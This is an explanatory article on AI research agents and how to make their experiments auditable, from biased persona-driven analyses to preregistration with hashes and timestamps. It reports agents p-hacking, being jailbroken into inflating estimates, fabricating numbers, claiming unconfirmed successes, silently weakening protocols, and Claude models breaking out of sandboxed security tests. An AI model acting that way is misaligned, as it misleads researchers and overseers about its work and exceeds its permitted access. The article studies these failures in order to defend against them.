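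The researchers chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a character for the agent to adopt. On immigration, one persona favoured looser laws and the other favoured tougher ones. All the agents were copies of Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. Both sides had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody told them to look for a particular answer.

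Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, read the results and decided what to try next. At the end it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. It also had to write a clean script that reproduced this model and contained no code from the other 99. Anyone who ran the script would get the reported number exactly.

With 20 agents for each persona, there were 160 final analyses. The two sides reported different results on all four questions. In the immigration study, the anti-immigration agents tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, and the pro-immigration agents tended to find the reverse. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two sides' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between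 the two political sides was 2.8 points. The agents' results also looked much more certain. The gap in Z statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear, so the two sides were finding opposite effects in data that contained no effect.

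Most of the 160 analyses passed review. Reviewers received a summary of each final analysis, including its sample, variables and statistical model, and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer built on a different language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. People with PhD-level training in statistics rated a sample of 40, with three raters for each analysis, without knowing that an AI had done the work. In 31 of the 40, or 78%, at least two of the three raters passed the analysis.

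The reviewers may have been right to pass these analyses, since each could be defensible even though the agent had picked it from 100. They had been told to accept any reasonable choice, even one they would not have made themselves, and had not been told about the other 99 models. But they were also poor at agreeing on which analyses were faulty. The AI reviewer and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40, or 70%. If the AI passed 86% of this sample, as it did overall, two reviewers who decided independently, with the same pass rates as the AI and the human majority, would agree about as often. So the pass rates are weak evidence that the analyses were sound.

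Miao and colleagues used the logs to separate two sources of bias, exploration and selection. Opposing agents got almost identical results in the first round, but the gap between them grew round by round as they chose which models to try. Miao and colleagues measure this exploration by how much the gap grew from the first round's average to the tenth's. Selection widened the gap again, because the agents chose final models that suited their personas better than their average tenth-round model did. Both contributed substantially to the bias on all four questions.

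During exploratory analysis, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent each ran a simple regression and found a slightly negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and planned to control for them. Both interpretations are defensible, but each agent was more willing to question a result that went against its position.

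The results also varied with the agents' choice of data. Models that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while models that used recent migration flows more often gave positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents.

Exploration makes the log harder to use. A reader can count the 40 tests in setting 17's log and correct for them, but counting the 100 models in one of these logs would not correct for the agent's persona, which influenced which 100 it tried. Miao and colleagues therefore propose an "m-value", which compares a reported result with a much wider set of analyses, including some by agents with other personas.

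The experiment pushed the agents harder than a passing mention of a belief would. They were told to recall their perspective at the start of every round, vary seven kinds of choice, and pick one model out of 100. The prompt also included a note that different control variables could change the sign of the result. The results show that an agent can reach a biased conclusion without being told to cheat, but they don't measure how biased agents are in ordinary use. The practical concern is that someone who disliked the first answer could easily ask for another, since one complete analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

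### Where agents resisted

Agents were harder to influence in other experiments. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets. One dataset came from a well-known study in which 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate and left the other decisions to the agent. They used five personas. One was neutral, one considered the hypothesis plausible, one considered it implausible, and two had instructions to look for supporting analyses. The stronger version of those instructions openly encouraged p-hacking.

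Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but asking agents for support had a large one. Depending on the dataset, agents were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to declare the hypothesis supported under the strongest persona than under the sceptical one.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and passed 3,303 runs, about two-thirds. It rejected 57% of runs with the strongest persona, compared with 23% of neutral ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 48% and 5%. So the auditor often caught deliberate searching when it could read the transcript. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Even the neutral agents often disagreed with each other, as human teams do.

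Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* According to Miao and colleagues' summary of that work and Bertran's, standard prompts and prompts that only hint at a direction shift the results only modestly. With explicit prompts, however, users could "jailbreak" the agents (get past their trained refusals) and make them inflate their estimates.

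Miao and colleagues present their result as a contrast because their agents needed only a stated belief to produce bias. The findings may still be compatible. Their agents also showed almost no bias in the first round, and it grew only as they repeatedly looked at results and tried again. A stated belief may have little effect on a single analysis but a much larger one over 100. Nobody has yet tested this directly by varying only the number of rounds.

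A prompt can also change the conclusion while barely changing the estimate. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex a well-known question about immigration and social policy. A prompt that asked for confirmation barely changed the estimates but reversed Claude Code's conclusion about the hypothesis. Codex hardly changed. A reviewer has a good chance of catching this kind of bias, because the paper reports both the estimate and the conclusion.

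The problem persists in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, and the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. Agents also sometimes selected strongly among results while claiming that they didn't. An agent can select results without intending to mislead anyone. If it looks at the effect of a minimum wage on teenagers and on adults, then writes about the group with the larger effect, the ordinary p value no longer applies.

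### Search, error and fabrication

News coverage has sometimes treated this as dishonesty. After Shah presented the work on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 at a research-integrity conference, NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the two agents had "engaged in misconduct". The experiments didn't test for intent, and "misconduct" here covers several problems that need different checks.

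| Problem | Source of the reported number | Result of rerunning the code | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed search | A real run, picked from many | The same number | Read the record of the other runs, or collect new data |
| Error | A real run of faulty code or of the wrong experiment | Usually the same number | Compare the code with the paper |
| Fabrication | No run at all | A different number, or none | Rerun the code, or check the logged output |

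The undisclosed small and invented datasets in Luo and colleagues' tests belong in the second row. The scores came from real runs, but the paper described a different experiment.

Errors of this kind are common. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes an audit of 30 tasks in which agents had to reproduce published experiments. The most frequent failures were incomplete execution (53.3%) and "silent protocol degradation" (20%), in which the agent weakens the experimental procedure without saying so. Checking only whether the program finished without crashing would have missed both.

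Wang, Li and colleagues compared research agents' claims with their sources, code and experiments in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026). Between 3.6% and 16.7% of the claims from the team's own system had unresolved mismatches, depending on the task and the type of comparison, and three rival systems had higher rates in every case. Agents also reason badly about good data. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that researchers annotated 619 scientific reasoning tasks and found that agents had ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them.

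Fabrication is different because there is no experiment behind the number. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) cites audits that found invented or inconsistent numbers in AI-written manuscripts. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though a check confirmed none of them. The gap between claimed and confirmed successes closed when the system required verification before accepting a claim. Some models will also fabricate on request. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* reports that when researchers tested 13 models, xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back.

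Agents pressed to find a particular result can fabricate it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results under prompts that encouraged them to find a matching analysis. Such a prompt can sound like good practice, for instance by asking the agent to try "alternative defensible approaches" and keep the one closest to the original. Some of the analyses were impossible to complete, which both agents correctly reported when the prompt didn't pressure them. When it did, they filled the gaps with plausible but wrong output, using numbers from the published paper. Anyone who read only the agent's final report could have mistaken those numbers for an independent reproduction.

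## What information would reviewers and replicators need?

A reviewer could judge the result for setting 17 from a list of the 40 settings and their p values, without the agent's full log. A replicator would not need the list but would need the training script, the data and the exact value of setting 17. An evidence package, the files that authors send with a paper so that others can check it, has to contain what each of them needs.

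### What a reviewer needs to judge a claim

Authors can show how many runs there were by supplying a run index with one row per run. If the agent trained the classifier five times with each new setting and five times with the default for comparison, the index would have 400 rows. Each row would point to a run record containing that run's code, settings, seed, inputs, outputs, time and outcome.

The index has to include failed runs and the reason for each failure. Some runs crash for reasons unrelated to the research question, such as a full disk. But if a setting makes training unstable, leaving out the runs that crashed will make the setting look better than it is. A run can also be labeled "failed" because its result was unwelcome. When The AI Scientist marks a run as buggy, for example, a reviewer should be able to see why.

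The reviewer also needs to know what the authors decided before they saw the results. A commitment record is a dated, unalterable statement of what the agent will test and how the authors will judge the result. A reviewer can compare it with the run index to find deviations from the plan. Authors who made no plan can say so, and the reviewer can treat the work as exploratory.

Papers about "autonomous" research can leave out a lot of human work. Someone may have restarted a stuck agent, corrected its code or picked the best of ten drafts. The astronomer Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, proposes a "supervision log" that records and timestamps every file change, whether a person or an agent made it. The log should also cover decisions that change no file, such as which draft to submit.

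Finally, the reviewer needs to know which run supports each claim. Barnes describes how an AI-written analysis can go wrong. A script in step 2 produces a data file, which step 8 uses to make a result. An agent later edits the script without telling the researcher, so nobody knows that the step 8 result is out of date. A claim map would help catch this. For every number and figure in the paper, it would list the runs and output files behind it, along with a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes.

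### What a replicator needs to repeat the work

Replicators need everything that could affect the outcome: code, software versions, hardware, data, models, prompts and the tools the agent could use. Even small omissions matter, since Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which trivial changes to a prompt's formatting changed a model's score by up to 76 points.

Someone reproducing the work needs the original seeds, while a replicator should draw new ones and needs to know how many the authors used.

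Reviewers and replicators need to know the computing budget. If a new method beats an old one after making ten times as many model calls, the extra calls may explain the whole gain. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who found that papers on agent benchmarks disclosed essentially nothing about the cost of running the models.

Barnes ranks AI-assisted analyses on a six-level scale called the PROOF Ladder. Level 1 requires version control and thorough tests, and Level 2 requires public data and a statement of how the researchers used AI. Level 3 adds instructions for reproducing the results, ideally byte for byte, with hashes to compare them. Level 4 adds the raw data, the history of changes, all the prompts and the supervision log. At Level 5 the researcher rebuilds the analysis with a different AI agent, and at Level 6 independent researchers publicly confirm that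 they have rebuilt it.

A rebuilt analysis will differ in small ways even if it is sound, so matching hashes is too strict a test. Barnes therefore asks authors to publish the range of values they would accept as agreement. For setting 17, they might require a gain of at least 0.3 percentage points, averaged over 20 new seeds. Without a range fixed beforehand, the author and the replicator can each change what counts as agreement after seeing the new result.

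Replicators would use the run index only to decide how many seeds to run. If it shows that the authors picked the best of 40 settings, the published gain is probably larger than the real one, and the replicator should run enough seeds to detect a smaller gain.

Authors have to keep these records from the first day. Barnes used AI agents to build vaibify, a program that helps researchers reach Level 3, and lost most of the early prompts.

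### What research agents disclose now

Few research agents come with records this full. For their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues searched for work on research agents from 2023 to June 2026 and added a few older systems for contrast. They started with 125 distinct candidates, kept 35 and coded 26 from their full text. One of the 26 was a study and another was a position paper, leaving 24 working systems.

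One coder recorded seven things about each system: which stages of research it carries out, how autonomous it is, how its developers evaluated it, which materials they released, where people step in, how anyone checks that its ideas are new, and whether the developers disclose the number of attempts and the rule for selecting results. The survey turns part of this list into a checklist for reviewers and adds three items that the coder did not measure.

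| Checklist item | Problem it addresses | Minimum evidence | Systems disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of human involvement | Hidden human labour | A list of those points | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Code | Runs that nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Attempts and selection policy | Selective reporting | Number of attempts and selection rule | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Seeds or traces | Runs that nobody can reproduce | Material that allows a rerun | 9 of 24 (38%) |
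| Novelty check | Old ideas presented as new | The method and a sampled check | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Source and strength of baselines | Comparison with a weak rival | Source and tuning budget | Not measured |
| Independent evaluation | A system approving its own work | An evaluator other than the generator | Not measured |
| Preregistered hypotheses | Biased choice of problems | A timestamped registration | Not measured |

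The 38% figure for seeds or traces makes releases look more complete than they are, because a system counted if its developers released either one. The system-by-system coding shows that developers released both for at most two of the 24 systems. Yet the checklist's guidance defines a trace as a seed plus the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs needed to reconstruct a run.

The 83% for code is also less reassuring than it looks, because Ding and colleagues did not test whether the code runs. They cite another team that tried to replicate 18 published studies centred on language models and could not fully reproduce any of the studies whose code ran.

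The figure for selection policies is less certain. A second coder checked ten of the systems on four of the seven dimensions and agreed with the first coder on 90% of ratings for released materials, 60% for both selection and novelty checks, and 50% for autonomy. But the second coder read only the abstracts, which seldom mention such details, so the disagreements don't show that the first coder was wrong. A disclosed policy can also be unsound. The AI Scientist v2 counts as disclosing its policy, but its selection step is one of the two that responded when researchers reversed the test scores.

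The checklist is a good start, but a reviewer of machine-run experiments would also need an item linking claims to runs and one for the total computing budget. The checklist omits the budget even though Ding and colleagues argue elsewhere in the survey that readers can't interpret a gain without knowing how much computing it took.

### LoopTitan's 482 run records

*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, provides a much fuller record. It studied a type of language model that passes data through some of its layers twice, which supporters had reported improves the model without making it larger. Tian and colleagues built a control model with the same number of layer passes but no reuse. With one common training algorithm, the reusing model's prediction error was 6.3 thousandths of a bit per byte of text lower than a standard model's, and the control's was 7.0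 lower, so reuse itself gained nothing.

Tian and colleagues released a record of 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 runs that failed or that someone stopped. The record helps readers check whether the team tried many controls and reported only the one that closed the gap. Most papers don't give readers enough information to check this.

AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, but within limits that people set. Researchers wrote or approved a specification for each study. It named the models to compare and the only differences allowed between them, and it fixed the shared settings, the criteria for an answer and a budget in GPU hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). The researchers also kept control of four decisions, though they could delegate them:

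- approving new work, or a change to what a study compares
- merging changes into the code
- launching runs that would exceed the budget
- concluding a study.

This makes LoopTitan less autonomous than an agent left alone overnight. It is still a useful model for record-keeping, because the software creates each run record before assigning the run a processor. The record fixes the code version, the full configuration, and hashes of the data and the software environment. The rules forbid agents to stop a run to save money, and allow them to repeat one only after an infrastructure failure, not because its result looks wrong.

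A separate program then compares each run with the specification, using the run's recorded settings rather than the agent's account of them. It lists undeclared differences, runs that match no planned model, and planned models that have no run.

The surviving record of one of the 12 studies is detailed. The team published its specification and four predictions on 3 November at 10:28 UTC. By 13:42 it had launched eight runs and checked them against the specification. All eight finished, using 315 of the 640 budgeted GPU hours.

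One prediction was that halving the contribution of the standard model's middle layers would reduce its error by more than 2 units. In the registered test, which used a single seed, the error fell by 4.0, so the prediction held. Averaged over three seeds, the reduction was only 1.4, which is within the noise. The team had based its 2-unit threshold on how much results varied between seeds in an older version of the code. Tian and colleagues report both figures. They also report a failed prediction that the error would change by less than 2 units, when it changed by 2.3.

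An outsider could use this record to count the runs behind a result, look for controls that the paper leaves out, and check that the predictions came before the runs that tested them. A replicator could retrieve the exact version of the code and launch a run with one command. Each run in the November study took about 39 GPU hours, so many laboratories could repeat one. Tian and colleagues also released 17 trained models, so anyone can recompute their scores without retraining them.

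Run records describe the experiments but not the reasoning that led an agent to propose them. The discussions are in Chinese, so many reviewers would need a translation. Even with full records, the evidence is thin because all but nine models had only one seed. Reviewers would also have to consider whether the logs are truthful, since the team ran the software that produced them.

### What authors can't or won't release

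LoopTitan was an easy case for disclosure because it used public data and its developers wanted others to adopt their software. Other authors will have records that are too large, too private or too valuable to publish in full.

The size of the logs is the easiest obstacle to deal with. Anthropic searched its own logs after its Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were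 flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as these four.

Software can therefore search a collection of logs too large for anyone to read, but only if its owners know which logs exist. A research paper needs a much smaller index. Even at ten kilobytes a row, an index of LoopTitan's 482 runs would take up less than 5 of the 100 megabytes that NeurIPS allows for supplementary files. Authors could store the full logs in a public archive and include each log's hash in the index.

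A hospital that can't publish patient records can still let an approved checker run the code inside its secure system and confirm by hash that the data file is the original. Barnes's Level 3 allows this because it doesn't require authors to release all the raw data. Level 4 does, so a study of confidential records couldn't meet Level 4 as written. The agent's trace needs the same protection as the data, because when an agent prints rows of a table, the trace records them.

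Traces can also contain passwords and access keys. Authors can remove these with little loss if they mark each removal. Deciding what to share is harder when the method itself is dangerous, such as a new way to break into widely used software. Some authors will reasonably show such records only to selected reviewers.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show what readers lose when they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. In October, three METR researchers assessed part of the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low,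 mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring, another reason for confidence, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A favourable selection of evidence can mislead reviewers of a risk report, just as it can mislead reviewers of a research paper. Even the METR team saw only what Anthropic had put in the internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, though it made no redactions.

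For a second review, Anthropic supplied much more, including extensive data from outside the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk had been redacted. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other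 developers how to go faster.

METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Journals could require the same statement when authors show records only to reviewers. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers but would know which conclusions they could not check.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, and a replicator may then be unable to use the same version, even with a confidentiality agreement. If the model only wrote the code for an experiment on image classifiers, anyone can still run the saved code. But if the paper makes a claim about the model itself, researchers can reanalyze the saved outputs but can't repeat the experiment. Barnes prefers open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep.

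### Minimum contents of an evidence package

The minimum list below combines the survey's checklist with LoopTitan's run records, Barnes's supervision log and tolerances, and METR's statement about redactions. A harness can save most of this material automatically, but people have to write the plan, the reasons for deviations and the statement of what they have withheld.

| Item | Minimum contents | Mainly for |
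|---|---|---|
| Commitment record | Dated hypotheses, main measure, planned runs, and rules for stopping and selecting; or a statement that no plan existed | Reviewer |
| Run index | One row for every run, including failed and stopped ones, with its time, settings, seed, outcome and any reason for exclusion | Both |
| Run records | Code version, full configuration, outputs, errors, and hashes of the data and software environment | Both |
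| Claim map | The runs, output files and calculations behind each number and figure | Reviewer |
| Deviations | Each departure from the plan, its date and reason, and whether the authors had seen the results | Reviewer |
| Human involvement | Who stepped in, when, and what they changed or chose | Reviewer |
| Agent details and trace | Exact model versions, prompts, tools, and the log of actions and outputs | Both |
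| Code and environment | A runnable repository, software versions, hardware, and a command for each main result | Replicator |
| Data | The files or a way to apply for access, with hashes and the division into training, validation and test data | Replicator |
| Computing budget | Total processor hours, model calls and cost, including abandoned runs and the tuning of baselines | Both |
| Tolerances | The range of new results that the authors would accept as agreement | Replicator |
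| Withheld material | What is missing, why, who has seen it, and which conclusions depend on it | Both |

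## How can a plan be fixed before the results exist?

An agent can write a sensible plan in seconds, as easily after an experiment as before it. If the paper about setting 17 came with a file naming setting 17 as the one to test, a reviewer would want to know when the agent wrote that file and how many similar files it had written. A reviewer can rely on a commitment record only if it has four properties.

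| Property | What it means | How authors can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The released plan is the one the authors committed to | A hash of the file |
| Dated | The plan existed by a certain time | A timestamp from an outside service, or a deposit in a public registry |
| Complete | The authors have not hidden rival plans | A public count of every plan, including those that failed |
| Blind | Neither the authors nor their agents had seen the results | Data, random numbers or a model that they could not reach when they made the plan |

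Software can easily supply the hash and the timestamp, but completeness and blindness are harder to show because they depend on what the authors and their agents did outside the file.

### Hashes and secret random values

SHA-256, the most common method, gives a file of any size a 64-character hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. An author can therefore publish only the hash in March and release the plan with the paper in June. Readers compute the hash of the released plan, and if it matches the one from March, the plan hasn't changed.

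Authors may want to keep a plan private until then so that competitors can't copy it. But a hash hides a text only if outsiders can't guess it. Suppose the plan is one sentence in standard wording, "Retest setting N against the default", and N has 40 possible values. A competitor can hash all 40 versions and see which one matches. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, left hashes of the word lists that their software uses to block confidential material out of their records, because an outsider could have tested guesses against them.

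An author can protect a short plan by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. Nobody can guess a random 256-bit number, so the competitor can no longer test the 40 candidates. The author keeps the number secret until releasing it with the plan. The author still can't cheat by switching plans, because that would require finding another number that produces the same hash.

### Outside timestamps

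Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that a hash can show that a document hasn't changed, but not when it was written. Serval recorded hashes for eleven planning documents in a study of how language models lose track of long tasks. The documents' dates come from Git, a program that keeps old versions of files and labels each one with the time on the author's computer. An author can set that clock to any date or rewrite the history later, so readers have to trust the author about dates from a private Git repository.

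An outside timestamp doesn't depend on the author's clock. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes the simplest kind. The author sends the hash to a timestamping company, which adds the current time, signs the two together and sends them back. This takes seconds, and anyone can check the signature later, but readers have to trust the company to keep its clock accurate and its signing key secure.

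OpenTimestamps, a free service, avoids relying on one company. Its servers combine many people's hashes into a single hash and write it into Bitcoin's public ledger, which thousands of computers store. The program *prereg*, from reproducible-science, freezes research plans and automatically sends each plan's hash to OpenTimestamps. Only the hash leaves the author's computer. The proof usually takes a few hours to complete, and the date of the Bitcoin entry is then the latest date on which the author could have written the plan. Bitcoin's clock can be off by an hour or more, so the entry can't establish whether a plan came before a run if the two were only minutes apart.

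A public registry such as OSF dates the plan too. It also links the plan to a named account and keeps a copy that the author can't quietly delete.

All these methods show that a plan existed by a certain time, but not that the experiment hadn't already happened. To show that the plan came first, the run record has to contain something that didn't exist before the plan, such as the plan's hash. If the harness writes that hash into the log when a run starts, and the log is genuine, the log can't be older than the plan.

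### Logs and amendments

Plans can change for good reasons, such as a corrupt data file or a measure that can't be computed as described. If authors edit the original plan, readers can't tell which parts came first, so *prereg* never allows changes to a frozen file. Small deviations go into a dated log, while a new hypothesis or success criterion needs a separate amendment with its own hash and timestamp.

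The log is append-only, meaning people can add entries but can't alter old ones without leaving a trace. Its first entry contains the hash of the plan, and each later entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewords the third entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. But if someone deletes the last entry, the remaining hashes still match. To catch this, reproducible-science stores a separate count of the entries. Someone who edits both the log and the count will still pass the basic check, and only the project's Git history would show the deletion. Authors could make most such deletions detectable by publishing the hash of the latest entry every day.

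An amendment has to record what its author already knew. In *prereg*, the author picks one of four levels: nothing run, no results seen, results not opened, or results seen. If the project keeps a ledger of its runs, the software rejects any amendment whose author claims to know less than the ledger shows. The software still allows amendments written after the results are in, but labels them as such.

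Zhou and Yu also require authors to report the outcome under both the old rule and the new one if whoever proposed the amendment had seen the relevant results. This requirement is especially useful for autonomous loops, because an agent that proposes a change has usually just read the latest output.

### A committed test of setting 17

With these tools, the agent from the invented example could commit to a fair test of its favourite setting. It would go as follows.

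1. After the exploratory night, the agent picks setting 17. Its plan begins with that history: 40 settings, 400 runs, all results seen.
2. The plan then describes one new test. The harness will train 20 models with setting 17 and 20 with the default, all with new seeds, and compare their accuracy on held-out images with a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level. It will repeat a run only after a hardware or disk failure. The authors will report the result either way.
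3. The harness adds a secret random number to the file, computes the hash, and deposits it in a registry or sends it to a timestamp service.
4. Once the timestamp has come back, the harness starts the runs and writes the plan's hash into each run record.
5. Run 31 stops because the disk is full. The harness repeats it and adds a dated entry to the log, stating that nobody has opened any results yet.
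6. The authors release the plan, the random number, the timestamp, the log and all the run records. A reader recomputes the hash, checks that the timestamp is earlier than the first run, and confirms that the index lists 40 planned runs and one repeat.

This procedure keeps the chance of announcing a false improvement at 5%. The agent could instead have committed, before the first night, to a list of all 40 settings and a threshold of 0.00125 for each. The p value of 0.02 would not have met that threshold. That plan needs no extra runs, but its strict threshold would miss many real improvements that a second, dedicated test would find.

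### Twenty hidden plans

An agent can follow all six steps and still mislead its readers. Suppose it follows them for 20 useless settings, with a separate plan, random number and timestamp for each. If each setting has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The authors could then release the plan for that one and not mention the other 19.

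The released plan is almost worthless as evidence, even though it is unchanged, correctly dated and blind, because with 50 hidden plans the chance of at least one false success is 92%.

Cryptography makes it easier to file many plans and reveal only one that succeeded. Nobody can tell what plan a hash stands for until the author reveals it, and OpenTimestamps doesn't require an account, so a reader can't look up how many hashes an author has filed. If readers knew that there were 20 plans, they could lower the threshold for each test to 0.0025, and the chance of any false success would fall to just under 5%.

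*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) mentions two defences that registries have. AsPredicted, a registry with a short form, flags and blocks submissions that nearly duplicate earlier ones. OSF lets authors keep a plan private only for a limited time and then makes it public. The duplicate check is the weaker defence, since a language model can easily word the same plan in 20 ways. OSF's rule does reveal hidden plans, but possibly long after the paper has been published, and only to readers who search for them.

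A loop that makes dozens of plans a day needs a more automatic method. The harness could enter every plan in a single chained log, number it, and block any run that doesn't belong to a plan. If a paper relied on plan 14, readers would then know that 13 others came before it. The authors would have to register the log publicly when the project begins, because otherwise they could keep several logs and show only the best. Numbering the plans stops careless selection and makes deliberate selection riskier, but a determined cheat could still run a second project under another name.

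In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) studied whether AI agents can tell when their stored memories include something out of date, such as a cancelled plan. They wrote 106 predictions into their repository, each before the run that tested it, and report that 34 failed. Reporting the failures gives readers more reason to trust the other 72. But many of the predictions followed up on earlier results, and their dates come from the repository's own history.

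### How three studies dated their plans

Three other papers from 2026 fixed their plans with hashes or version histories, and they differ in how much a reader has to take on trust.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) has the strongest record of fixing a plan before the results. The study tested AI agents that inherit notes from earlier work and can check the sources of only two notes before making a decision. For the first experiments, Nakayashiki hashed the plan and dated it through OpenTimestamps before the first scored run, but deposited it in a public registry only afterwards. Nakayashiki rightly states that this was not a preregistration. The timestamp establishes the plan's date, but until a plan is in a registry, outsiders can't tell whether it was one of several.

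For the later experiments, Nakayashiki deposited the whole package before running them. One of these, a run of 900 episodes, corrected a mistake in the original frozen materials. One text gave the agents three days before a supply contract expired, but another document listed the new supplier's start-up time as six weeks. In the original run, making agents check the outdated note's source raised the share of correct decisions by 61 percentage points. With the one sentence corrected, the gain was 73 points. Nakayashiki reports both figures and doesn't average them. Without a frozen plan, an author could have replaced the lower figure with the higher one.

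The success criterion for a second 900-episode run was a gain of at least 50 points, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 38. This criterion was public before the first model call, so readers can be confident that nobody loosened it to fit the result. The gain was 81 points, with an interval from 74 to 87.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) recorded its rules before running the experiment. In this study, a language model plays a text adventure and has to say whether it has finished its quest, and the game software records the correct answer. Bronder saved the rules for one series of games at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July and launched the run 18 seconds later. The run's log contains the identifier of the saved version, which Git computes as a hash of the files, and a flag showing that nobody had altered them since. Nobody could have known that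 identifier before the rules were written, so if the log is genuine, the rules were written before the run.

An 18-second gap is fine as long as the order is clear, and an agent that runs experiments all night needs to commit about that fast. But no outsider saw the rules during those 18 seconds, and the log can't show earlier runs that Bronder might have discarded. Bronder discloses other weaknesses in the record. The rules for an earlier series were drafted while its games were already running, though before anyone read the results. Another run, launched from the same saved version, was flagged for unsaved changes, which Bronder thinks were probably to an analysis script. Bronder plans to use a registry and outside timestamps for the next series.

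*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) has weaker evidence that its plan came before its results. The pilot study tested whether an AI agent returns to its old behaviour after someone restores its original description of itself. Tallam wrote down the rule for success on 16 April and ran the experiment on 18 April, but both dates come from a private Git repository, and Tallam calls the preregistration "self-asserted". Tallam later deposited the repository in Zenodo, a public archive. This makes the dates only partly checkable, although Tallam treats them as checkable. Anyone can now read the history and see that it is consistent, but Zenodo received the files after the run, so it can't confirm what they contained before it.

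Tallam's paper also shows why readers need the code as well as the plan. The plan required the effect to pass a threshold in both of the model families tested, but the program that reported the verdict accepted a pass in either one. All four measurements passed, so both rules gave the same result, and Tallam corrected the program 42 seconds after saving the verdict. If only one family had passed, the program would have wrongly reported success. A harness could avoid this by hashing the analysis script together with the plan.

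### When a trial costs cents

Timestamps can't show what the authors knew when they made the plan. Blindness to the results can also end partway through a study, as it did in Serval's. Serval ran two follow-up experiments under one plan. The results of the one that finished first were read three times while the other was still collecting data, when that other experiment had completed 1, 5 and then 10 of its 20 pairs of runs. Serval's AI coding assistant did the first reading. Serval disclosed all this, didn't change the protocol and ran the second experiment to its planned size, so the early looks couldn't have affected when it stopped.

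In an autonomous loop, neither the researchers nor the agent should have had access to the results before the plan is fixed. A researcher may honestly declare that they have seen no results even though the agent that drafted the plan has several hundred in its context.

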